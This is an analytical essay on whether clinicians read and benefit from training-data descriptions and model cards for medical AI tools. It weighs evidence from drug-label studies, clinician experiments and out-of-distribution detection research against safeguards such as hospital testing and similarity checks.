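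Even a complete log of card openings could be misread. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model issues 40 alerts a day, or 14,600 a year, to a staff of 500 clinicians. If every clinician opened and read the card once, when the hospital introduced the model, the log would contain one opening for every 29 alerts. An official could correctly say that clinicians rarely opened the card during care, although all had read it. Researchers would need to count readers as well as openings, and test what the readers remembered months later.

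Some clinicians may not have known that the cards existed. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published the month before the requirement began, urged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their leaders and software developers, and added that the information could help them comply with other federal rules, including the one on discrimination. A physician who has to ask for a card is less likely to read it than one who finds it next to the alert. Low use in the first year could reflect poor access as well as lack of interest.

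### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often ask for more information about AI tools. In comments to the FDA in 2021, clinician groups asked for details of training data, while industry resisted. Manufacturers would have paid to provide the details, so clinician groups could ask for them without deciding whether they were worth the expense.

In the Coalition for Health AI's survey, which was not limited to clinicians, support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and risks, and for testing it for bias in real use and for fairness between groups of patients (California Department of Justice, 2026). Most of this information is about how a tool performs, not about its training data.

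Other evidence of demand is about the tools rather than their labels. WEDI, an industry group for the electronic exchange of health data, told ONC it had heard that physicians found decision support valuable, but a physician can value a sepsis alert without ever reading its label.

Most clinicians interviewed about using TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, could not explain how it differed from the hospital's older alert, although they all preferred TREWS. The interviews do not establish whether they had never read a description of the system or had read one and forgotten it.

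#### Asking for information and using it

Lack of time explains part of the gap between asking for information and using it. A physician who calls training data important in a survey still has to give up something else to read about it. If a card takes five minutes to read, a physician who consulted it for each of 20 patients would spend 100 minutes of the shift on one tool. A physician who read it only once would have to remember the relevant fact when the right patient arrived, perhaps months later.

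People may also want information to be public without intending to read it themselves. Physicians might support model cards but never open one, because they expect their hospital's AI committee to examine the training data or hope that manufacturers will choose data more carefully if they have to describe it.

There is a similar gap between what physicians say about alerts and what they do with them. In the survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, most physicians found alerts helpful, but more than half admitted dismissing them unread. Those alerts were already on the screen, so fewer clinicians will probably read a label they have to look for, even among those who say it is useful.

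### Whether prescribers follow drug labels

Drug labels are much older than AI labels, and they too contain more than a busy clinician can easily absorb. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, found that US labels listed about 70 side effects on average. FDA puts the most serious dangers in a boxed warning with a black border at the start of the label.

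Prescribing data provide an indirect test of whether these warnings work. If prescribers read a new warning and accept it, dangerous prescriptions should become less common. In *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) looked for this effect with a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer sent letters to health professionals.

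The researchers compared the years before and after the change at two managed-care organisations and a state Medicaid programme. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26 to 24 per cent at the first site, 30 to 28 at the second and 60 to 58 at the third. The prominent warning about a lethal risk, backed by letters, had very little effect on this share.

Repeated warnings had more effect for troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could cause liver failure. Graham, Drinkard and colleagues (2001), in *Liver Enzyme Monitoring in Patients Treated With Troglitazone*, found that the share of patients who had a liver test before treatment rose from 15 to 45 per cent over four rounds of FDA action. But fewer than 5 per cent had all the recommended tests by the third month of treatment. Monthly tests are harder to keep up than a single test at the first prescription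 because someone has to remember the advice long after reading it. A clinician who reads about an AI tool's training data when the hospital introduces it would also have to remember that information long afterwards.

*Adherence to Black Box Warnings for Prescription Medications in Outpatients* (Lasser and colleagues, 2006) seems to give a much more favourable picture. Of 324,548 outpatients who received a medication in 2002, only 0.7 per cent received a prescription that violated a boxed warning. Most of the difference from the cisapride study is probably because Lasser and colleagues divided by everyone who received any drug, including the many patients whose drugs had no boxed warning, while Smalley and colleagues divided by users of one dangerous drug. If a tenth of the outpatients had taken a drug with a boxed warning, the violation rate among them would have been 7 per cent.

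These studies did not record whether anyone had read the label. Some prescribers may have known about the cisapride warning and decided that the patient needed the drug anyway, just as some clinicians override a correct alert for a good reason. Others may have followed a warning they had never seen because a pharmacist phoned them. Prescribing data therefore cannot show how many prescribers read the label, but they show that adding a warning to it may not be enough to change practice.

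### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The information on a drug's label reaches prescribers by many routes. Pharmacists know the main contraindications, reference books and apps repeat them, and companies build them into the databases behind prescribing alerts. The physician who ordered morphine for the woman with the broken wrist may never have opened the drug's label, but the software still warned that morphine was dangerous with diazepam. A label can protect patients as long as someone reads it and passes on its warnings.

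The description of the training data for the tool that checked her CT scan had no such way of reaching the physician unless the radiology department passed it on. Clinicians would therefore probably respond less to AI labels than they do to boxed warnings.

Clinicians can also share experience with a drug more easily than experience with an AI tool. Morphine is the same drug in every hospital, and what a physician learned about its dangers as a student still applies decades later. An AI tool may change with each new version, and its accuracy can vary between hospitals, as it did in evaluations of Epic's sepsis model. A colleague's advice about the tool may therefore be out of date or apply only to another hospital.

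A contraindication is also an instruction to the prescriber. The cisapride warning listed the drugs and illnesses that made cisapride dangerous, so a prescriber could check the patient against the list. A statement that a model was trained on scans from two university hospitals contains no such instruction. If many prescribers failed to act on the explicit warning, it would be optimistic to expect more of them to act on the vaguer statement.

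Instructions for other medical devices are a closer legal comparison because an AI device's label belongs to the same category. But staff can learn to use much physical equipment by watching a colleague or a demonstration instead of reading the manual, and some mistakes are obvious at once, as when a blocked tube sets off a pump's alarm. An AI tool that works badly on an unfamiliar scanner may produce a result that looks no different from a correct one, so practice alone may never teach staff the limits described in its instructions.

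### Shorter labels

If clinicians ignore labels because they are long and hard to find, a better label might solve the problem. Sendak and colleagues designed their one-page "Model Facts" label in 2020 for this reason. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, by DIHI, the Duke University institute behind the label, explains that the first Model Facts label was for the institute's Sepsis Watch model. Anyone may adapt the label for free, including for commercial products, if they credit the institute.

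The label influenced HTI-1, which cited it several times, but the rule required more information, so DIHI had to revise the label. A clinician with a minute to spare needs a few facts about when not to trust the tool, while a committee deciding whether to buy it may need all 31 source attributes. A single page is unlikely to serve both well, so a hospital could give clinicians a short version and keep the full card for the committee.

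In *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023), the legal scholar Sara Gerke called for AI devices to have labels in a standard format modelled on food labels. Standard labels would let readers compare products and find the same fact in the same place. In 2025 Gerke proposed a simple mark, like those on the front of food packages, that a clinician could take in at a glance.

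Such a mark would be much easier to read than a model card, but someone would first have to decide which tools deserve it. It would also leave out most of the detail. If a tool works well in older patients but is untested in younger ones, a favourable mark could reassure a physician treating a 34-year-old when a longer label would have raised a doubt.

Some evidence suggests that a better format helps people who are already looking at a label. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects on members of the US public. In one of their two randomised trials, participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the table or the usual small-print summary. When asked which drug they would take, 68 per cent of those given the table chose the more effective one,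 compared with 31 per cent of those given the summary.

That trial tested how well people understood information that researchers had asked them to look at, whereas clinicians on a busy shift would first have to choose to look. Sendak and colleagues proposed a label design but did not test whether clinicians read it or made better decisions with it. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning clinicians to receive a link to the full card, the one-page label or a mark beside the tool's output. It could then record what each clinician opened unprompted and ask them a month later which patients the tool was unsuitable for.

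## If clinicians read training-data descriptions, would their decisions improve?

Some decisions would probably improve, mainly where the patient clearly differs from those in the training data, as when a tool that has not been tested on children is used on a child. In less obvious cases, the description is a poor guide to whether the tool's output is right, and acting on the description could make care worse. No trial seems to have given clinicians a training-data description, varied how well it fitted the patient and measured their decisions, so the evidence comes from knowledge of how the tools work and from related experiments.

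### How the check would work

Under the scheme, a physician reads the manufacturer's description of a device's training data before using the device on a patient, judges how far the data cover the patient's demographic characteristics, and decides whether the device is suitable. The clearest account of the scheme is in Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), though the US policy institute criticises the scheme and wants software to do the comparison instead.

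Paragon does not attribute this exact procedure to anyone, but others have asked for something similar. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the population in the model's data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and which patients the developers had included or excluded.

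The clinicians thought a section on "class imbalance" (how unevenly the data are split between categories) was important for the comparison, but they found the example they saw overwhelming and too technical. They may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since 18 of the 26 clinicians invited didn't take part. Eight of those 18 said they lacked the time.

Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, propose seven questions for clinicians to ask about any AI tool. One of them, "Were patients like mine studied?", covers the make-up of the data, the care setting and the tool's results in different groups, so it is a broader check than the one Paragon criticises. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* argues that clinicians must learn to do their own checks, using documents like the leaflets that come with medicines,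 but acknowledges that they lack the training, the time and the information from manufacturers.

Not every clinician wants to read training-data descriptions. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a working group that the UK's medicines and devices regulator convened. The clinicians in the group were more interested in a model's overall performance and in whether regulators had approved it than in technical details, but they did want to know which facts about the patient the model relied on.

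The description would give the physician two reasons to doubt the tool for the woman with the broken wrist: her age and the hospital's scanner. The physician could not tell from it whether the tool is less reliable for her, or by how much.

### Paragon's objections

#### Repeating the check for every patient

Paragon doubts that physicians will consistently review the description for each patient. This prediction is plausible but weakly supported. Paragon's only evidence is that physicians often neglect drug labels, for which it cites a 2018 blog post.

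A physician may not need to reread the description every time they use a tool, because it changes only when the manufacturer changes the model. A radiologist who uses one tool every day could learn its two or three main limits once, as physicians do with a drug's main contraindications. This would be harder for an emergency physician who receives results from a dozen tools and operates none of them. Paragon also points out that if another health system took the images, the physician may not have the description.

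#### Unusual patients in well-represented groups

A model that reads scans usually receives only the image, not a description such as "woman aged 34". It detects edges and textures from the pixel values, then combines these into larger structures. The training data could therefore include scans of thousands of women in their thirties and still contain nothing resembling the scan of a woman that age with a metal plate in her skull.

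Evidence supports this objection. *Benchmarking bias* (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures that performed worst when the bone or joint looked abnormal, as in Paget's disease. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle and often misshapen. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the tool in 86 instances. They were right in 76, and in 52 of those the tool had missed a fracture.

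The radiologists could see these mistakes in the images, but a summary of the training patients' ages would not have revealed them. Specialists who examine the image themselves therefore have some protection when a case is unusual, whether or not they have read about the training data, but physicians who see only the tool's result do not.

#### Good results in poorly represented groups

A tool can work well for patients who were rare in its training data, as it did for those under 40 in the FDA's fictitious screening example. Paragon offers no measured example of its own, but it claims only that under-representation does not prove a device will fail. If a bleed looks much the same in two groups, a model trained on one may detect it in the other.

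A physician who rejects the tool for this reason may deprive the patient of a benefit. Paragon discusses Vandersluis and Savulescu's proposal for "selective deployment", which means using an algorithm in groups where it performs well and withholding it where developers expect it to perform poorly or unpredictably. For example, they would not use a breast cancer algorithm on men if it had been trained only on women.

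Whether ignoring the algorithm is wise depends on what replaces it. If a radiologist will read the scan anyway, ignoring the algorithm does little harm. In a clinic with no specialist, the alternative may be a less accurate guess by someone with little training in reading scans. The training-data description doesn't help the physician compare the algorithm with the alternative.

#### Scanners and technique

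Paragon also objects that checking demographic characteristics misses differences between images that are unrelated to the patient. Imaging machines vary in contrast and resolution. In a heart ultrasound, the angle at which the operator holds the beam affects the measured thickness of the heart wall.

An AI model's performance can differ greatly between sets of images. Heming and colleagues report that a chest X-ray model's sensitivity and specificity differed by 23 per cent between images from two makes of machine. They also describe a test in which four models had lower sensitivity and higher specificity for emergency patients, and the reverse for inpatients.

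This is a good argument against looking only at age, sex and race, but a manufacturer can list scanners in the description too. A hospital's scanners are the same for every patient, so the radiology department could compare them with the list once, before buying the tool. Technique is harder to cover because no label can describe how each operator holds the probe.

#### Plain mismatches

Some mismatches are easy to recognise, which is the best reply to Paragon. If a device's label states that nobody has tested it on children, a physician can see without statistics that the warning applies to a six-year-old. *SMART*, which proposes a template for model cards, includes an example card for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The card limits the model to outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis, so a physician would know at once that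 it excludes a 34-year-old.

A plain one-sentence warning could also prevent a tool from being used for the wrong purpose. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment. In one study, researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

When a tool trained on adults has not been tested in children, it is reasonable for a physician to want another opinion before relying on its result for a child. The tool might still work well in children, and a physician who avoided it would then lose its benefit.

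A warning that states who should not be assessed with the tool sets a limit on its use, as a drug's contraindication does, but a physician who reads that 4 per cent of the training patients were aged 12 to 17 has to work out the limit. Paragon's objections are much stronger against tables of training data than against such a warning.

### Training share and measured performance

A tool can be less accurate in a group that makes up a larger share of its training data. Suppose a tool checks scans for bleeding inside the skull. Older patients' brains have often shrunk and may show signs of earlier strokes, so bleeds are harder to detect, even for a model trained on many older patients. The numbers in the table are invented. In each group, 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool correctly clears 90 per cent of the others.

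| Age group | Share of training scans (%) | Bleeds detected (%) | Bleeds missed per 1,000 scans | Unflagged scans per missed bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5 | 94 | 6 | 136 |
| 40 to 79 | 60 | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| 80 and over | 35 | 78 | 22 | 38 |

A physician who knew only the training shares would worry most about patients under 40. If a radiologist urgently reviewed every unflagged scan in that group at the physician's request, they would read 816 scans and find six missed bleeds. A physician who knew the detection rates would request the same review for patients aged 80 and over. The radiologist would then read 832 scans and find 22 missed bleeds, nearly four times as many.

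A small test would make these detection rates uncertain. With 50 bleeds in each group, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 83 to 99 per cent for the youngest group and from 64 to 88 per cent for the oldest. The physician would have some reason to worry more about older patients, but could not be sure how large the difference was.

The groups used to report results also have to reflect what affects the model's accuracy. Heming and colleagues show that a mammography model was less accurate in patients with dense breasts, and note that Asian and Black patients have denser breasts on average. Results reported only by race could therefore show a gap caused by density. A physician who then distrusted the model for all Black women would trust it too little for those with low density and too much for white women with high density. Heming and colleagues want model cards to report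 results by anatomy, type of disease, equipment and hospital department as well as by social group.

Even a subgroup's average result may not apply to an unusual patient. A detection rate of 94 per cent in patients under 40 does not show how well the tool works on the few who have had brain surgery. A subgroup's share of the training data has the same weakness, but subgroup results at least measure the tool's performance.

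People also seem to understand a tool's results more easily than the make-up of its training data. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which Chen, Sundar and Jang showed 769 members of the public training images for a system that recognises emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, which could teach the system to associate race with emotion.

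In *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025), most participants noticed no bias in the training images. They tended to notice it only when the system made more mistakes with Black faces. The abstract concludes that the representativeness of training data is not an effective cue for communicating bias. Physicians might do better because they have more practice at judging whether study results apply to a patient. But the participants saw the skewed images, while a physician would have only a written summary.

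### Experiments on informing users

#### More information about the tool

The most direct evidence comes from *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and about a fictional AI tool called MedAssist that advised for or against treatment. Some read five sentences about the tool, while others read ten, which added where the developers had trained it, what data they had used and its area under the curve, a measure of accuracy.

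The extra information had no significant effect on whether physicians thought the tool had improved care or on what they decided. Physicians who read the longer version reported slightly more confidence in their decision, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The researchers did not vary whether the training data suited the patient, so the result does not show that physicians would ignore a mismatch. Good information should raise trust in suitable tools and lower it in unsuitable ones, so an average effect near zero does not necessarily mean the descriptions failed. The physicians also made decisions about an imaginary patient, and 420 of the 10,000 randomly sampled took part. Still, the study is evidence that adding a few sentences about training data will not by itself change decisions.

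#### Explanations of a biased model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could detect that a model was using the wrong information. Each participant saw written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause.

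The clinicians first diagnosed two cases alone, with 73 per cent accuracy. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

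| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy without heat map (percentage points) | Change in accuracy with heat map (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but the confidence interval ran from a worsening of 2.7 points to an improvement of 7.2. Some of the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the low-density bone typical of old age. Clinicians could have concluded from this that the model was estimating the patient's age instead of detecting pneumonia, but most evidently did not.

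Clinicians reading a training-data description have to make a similar inference. It is harder in one respect, because the description covers thousands of other people, while the heat map was about the patient in question and appeared beside the prediction. But a clear sentence such as "not tested in patients over 80" would be easier to understand than a coloured X-ray.

Newer work also offers little evidence that explanations help much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and explanations, and the last increase was not statistically significant. Because the AI improved their accuracy overall, the study was a better test of whether explanations add to good advice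 than of whether they protect against bad advice. Clinicians in the UK working group said that such explanatory displays would take too long to interpret in a busy clinic.

#### Descriptions of specific failures

Telling people exactly where a model fails has had better results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 members of the public online and gave each one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw the answers with warnings about where the system fails.

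Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95 per cent of the 20 ordinary items, 40 per cent of the five items from one difficult group and 20 per cent of the five from another. The warnings appeared beside the difficult items and stated either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or which two categories it tended to confuse.

In the review and bird tasks, participants who had both the AI and the warnings were more accurate than those working alone. Adding the warnings to the AI did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount in any task as a whole. The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six difficult groups, which consisted of two similar kinds of woodpecker. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than those with no AI, but participants who also saw the warnings did not.

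For the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help people correct the AI's mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but could not tell whether to override it. Similarly, an emergency physician who learns that a tool often misses small bleeds may not be able to find one on the scan, and would need to ask a radiologist.

The warnings gave the AI's measured accuracy rather than the make-up of its training data, and the researchers had already matched each warning to the items it concerned. Both differences from a training-data description probably helped. Physicians in a 2026 trial, who reasoned more accurately after seeing a reliability rating for each case, had the same advantage. Neither experiment shows that people would do as well if they had to find the AI's weakness in a document and work out for themselves when it applied.

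#### Deciding not to use the tool

The scheme assumes that a physician who rejects an unsuitable tool will do at least as well without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) raises a doubt about this. Clinicians making treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure were right 62 per cent of the time when working alone, 50 per cent with inaccurate AI advice, and 55 per cent when the system withheld advice it was likely to get wrong.

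Withholding the advice therefore recovered less than half of the loss, although the confidence intervals were wide. Clinicians also became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. This increase appeared only among clinicians with no experience of AI, so training might prevent it. A physician who decides not to use a tool may also respond differently from one whose software gives no answer.

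A list of gaps in the training data could do harm where clinicians already use a good tool too little, by giving them another reason to ignore advice that is usually right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of systems that offer a second opinion, in which ignoring the advice was a more common and more serious problem than trusting it too much.

### How much time the check would take

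The time needed for checks each day is the number of patients times the number of AI tools used on each patient times the minutes per check. Abdelqader and colleagues say a clinician can go through their seven questions in the time it takes to read an abstract. Their questions are for assessing a tool, not for checking it with every patient, but their figure is a useful starting point for estimating the minutes per check.

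The table is based on the assumptions that a physician sees 20 patients in a shift and uses three AI tools on each, and that one check in 50 finds a mismatch worth acting on. The times per check are also assumed, including two minutes to read an abstract.

| Method of checking | Time per check | Time per shift | Time per mismatch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the description each time | 2 minutes | 120 minutes | 100 minutes |
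| Reads a short summary beside the result | 20 seconds | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Compares the patient with remembered limits | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

Reading the description each time would take a quarter of an eight-hour shift, which no emergency department could spare. The other two methods are feasible, but they work only if the limits are few and simple. Even with the quickest check, clinicians would find nothing 49 times out of 50, equivalent to an alert with a positive predictive value of 2 per cent. They would probably learn to skip the check, as they learn to dismiss such alerts.

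### The chance that all five steps succeed

The chance that a description prevents an error is the product of the chances that each of the five steps succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

The percentages in the next table, except the totals, are assumptions. They apply to occasions when a clinician is about to rely on a tool for a patient unlike those in its training data. The first column of figures is for an ordinary description, such as a list of hospitals and age groups. The second assumes that the same description is complete and that every clinician reads it. The third is for a plainly stated limit, such as "not tested in children".

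| Step | Ordinary description (%) | Complete and always read (%) | Plain limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label contains the fact | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Clinician reads and remembers it | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Clinician sees that it bears on the patient | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Clinician changes the decision | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| The change is right | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **All five steps succeed** | **0.6** | **7.5** | **22** |

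Other assumptions would give different totals, but the total is rarely high when five uncertain steps must all succeed. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance, the whole sequence would succeed only a third of the time. Under the original assumptions, more than nine in ten mismatches would still lead to no useful change even if disclosure were perfect and every clinician read it. A plain limit does better even though only half of the clinicians read it, and it would succeed 44 per cent of the time if they all did.

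The last step also determines how much harm the check could do. It is set at 30 per cent for ordinary descriptions because a tool may be right about most patients who differ from its training data. At that rate, a physician would make more than two mistaken changes for every correct one. That could be acceptable if each change meant asking a radiologist to look at a scan sooner, but not if it meant withholding an urgent treatment that the tool had correctly recommended.

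## What can protect patients if clinicians do not read the label?

Several safeguards could protect patients even if no clinician reads the label. A hospital committee can test a tool before buying it, software can reject images it cannot handle, and regulators can act when a device fails. They differ in who has to do what, how often, and what happens if nobody does it.

| Safeguard | Who does what | How often | If nobody does it |
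|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | The physician compares the patient with the description | For every patient | The physician relies on the tool anyway |
| Hospital review | A committee reads the documents and tests the tool | Before purchase and after each update | An unsuitable tool runs on every patient |
| Similarity check | Software compares the image with the training data, and the physician responds to any warning | For every image | The physician relies on a doubtful result |
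| Refusal by the software | The manufacturer programs the tool's limits | Once per version | The tool gives results for unsuitable patients |
| Selective deployment | The manufacturer or hospital decides which groups get the tool | Once, then as new data arrive | The tool may harm groups for whom it works badly |
| Independent certification | An outside laboratory tests the device | Once per version | Buyers depend on the manufacturer's tests |
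| Monitoring after sale | Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators track failures | Continuously | Failures continue until someone notices |

### Hospital committees

Some opponents of the repeal of the US model-card rule argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic describes how such teams could ask for a card as evidence before a tool went live, and later use it to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did.

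A committee is better placed than a physician to use much of this information. Before the purchase, it can check whether the hospital's scanners match those used to produce the training data, and it has time to question the manufacturer about any mismatch.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that removing the rule moves work from developers to buyers, because each hospital must now devise its own questions for every algorithm. The article favours keeping the cards and making them machine-readable, with a record of each version, so that hospitals could check them continuously. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 source attributes in purchase contracts and again with every update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

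Reading a card is also no substitute for testing the tool on local patients, which many hospitals do not do. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested for bias. MedTech Dive notes that hospitals may have overstated their testing because of public concern about biased algorithms. Testing has since become more common. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57 per cent tested all or most for bias.

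Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those belonging to larger health systems, were more likely to test models. Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them, probably because building and testing require similar skills. In a press release quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Paige Nong, the study's lead author, said that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for very different patients. These hospitals are therefore often the least able to test a model, even though they have the most reason to.

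Besides money and expertise, a hospital needs enough cases to test a tool. Suppose a hospital runs a bleeding-detection tool on a year of past scans that include 60 bleeds, and the tool finds 54. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 80 to 95 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. If a small hospital has only ten bleeds in a year and the tool finds nine, the interval runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. Even if it ran the test correctly, the hospital might still not know whether the tool was safe, so small hospitals need to pool their results.

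### Comparing each patient's image with the training data

A committee's test shows how well a tool works on the hospital's patients in general, which may not help a patient with an unusual scan. Paragon Health Institute proposes an automatic check for such patients, called Digital Similarity Analysis. It would work as follows:

1. Before using the AI device, the hospital sends the patient's image to separate software run by the manufacturer or an outside company. The training images stay private.
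2. The software measures visual features of the image, such as its contrast and the shapes in it, with existing methods of image comparison. It does not copy the device's own processing, which is a trade secret.
3. It combines four measures into a score: how similar the image is to the training images as a whole, what share of them it closely resembles, how similar it is to the testing images as a whole, and how close the best match among the testing images is.
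4. If the image is too dissimilar, the software warns the physician.
5. The physician decides whether to do without the device, have someone check its result, or use the result with less confidence.

This comparison would avoid several weaknesses of a written description. The physician would not have to find a document or work out whether it applied, and the comparison would detect differences caused by the scanner or technician as well as the patient.

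The testing images would count for more in the score than the training images because they show how the device performed. But none of the four measures accounts for whether the device read the similar testing images correctly. If the patient's scan closely resembled three testing images in which the device had missed a bleed, the clinician would see a reassuring score instead of a warning.

Paragon calls the approach a hypothesis. Someone would still have to build the software and test how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. The institute suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, whose 1,380 facilities would supply varied patients and equipment. It acknowledges that an outlier does not necessarily mean the device will fail. A physician who receives the warning, like one who reads that few training patients were under 40, therefore still cannot tell whether the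 device is accurate for this patient.

Paragon says the software would not need FDA approval because it judges whether a device is suitable and does not perform the medical function itself. This may be wrong, because the US exemption for decision support excludes software that analyses medical images.

### How well software detects unusual images

Research on out-of-distribution detection, in which software tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data, offers some evidence on whether such a check could work. The mistakes it is meant to catch can be basic. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of software for retinal photographs, which may receive a picture of the outside of the eye or even a chest X-ray.

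*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes software that FDA scientists and others built to detect X-rays and CT scans that differ from the training images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. The software averages the features of the training images and measures how similar each new image's features are to that average. It flags an image if its similarity score is more than three standard deviations from the mean score of the training images.

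The detector flagged 98.4 per cent of images that were not chest X-rays, such as CT scans and X-rays of bones, and wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of adult chest X-rays. It was worse at telling children's chest X-rays from adults', flagging 85.4 per cent of the children's and wrongly flagging 14.9 per cent of the adults'. If a hospital used it to protect children from a tool trained on adults, and 20 of every 1,000 X-rays were of children, it would flag about 17 children and 146 adults, so only about one warning in ten would be correct.

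The researchers also found that simple statistics such as average brightness, along with measures of texture, could not reliably separate chest X-rays from other medical images. Digital Similarity Analysis would rely partly on general measures of appearance, so it may need features nearly as complex as those of the device it is checking.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) concluded in *OpenMIBOOD* that choosing the detection methods that work best on everyday photographs would probably give poor results in medicine. They tested 24 methods on 14 sets of medical images, covering tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. They also describe an earlier competition in which performance varied so much between types of abnormality that no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

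*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that many detectors rely on the features the AI model itself has learned. They therefore flag images whose features are unusual. A model trained to find bleeds may have learned to ignore everything else, including a metal plate in the skull. A scan showing the plate may then produce ordinary features, and the detector will not flag it, even if the plate hides a bleed.

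#### Detecting failures instead of unusual images

A detector can also look for signs that the model has made a mistake. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested this on a model that a Texas cancer centre already used to outline the liver on CT scans. The model consists of five versions trained on different parts of the data. The best detector measured how closely the five versions' outlines agreed and flagged scans on which they differed.

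The researchers tested the detector on 500 scans, including 100 from outside institutions in seven countries. Readers judged that the model had failed on 18 of the scans, and the detector caught all 18. A method based on the model's own confidence caught only nine, so a model's confidence may be a poor safeguard.

The result is impressive, but it rests on only 18 failures, so the true detection rate could be as low as 81 per cent. The detector also wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the good outlines from the centre's own scans and 23 per cent of those from outside. These made up about 68 false alarms, or roughly four in every five flags. Bennett and colleagues add that updating the model could make the detector's threshold less accurate. Someone would then have to find new failures to reset it, which is slow when failures are rare.

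Some detectors cannot catch the most dangerous mistakes. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes one that examines only the area a model has marked as a tumour, so it cannot warn about a tumour the model missed altogether. A similar detector would not have helped the woman with the broken wrist, because the risk in her case was that the tool had overlooked a bleed.

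#### Another alert

Even with a good detector, someone still has to act on the warning. In Paragon's proposal, that person is the physician, who would receive another alert and could override it. At the rates in the liver study, a department that processed 100 scans a day would get about 17 warnings, three or four of them correct. Staff there could check an outline by looking at it. An emergency physician told that a head scan is "dissimilar to the training data" has no such easy check, and can't tell from the warning whether the tool is likely to miss a bleed or to report one that isn't there.

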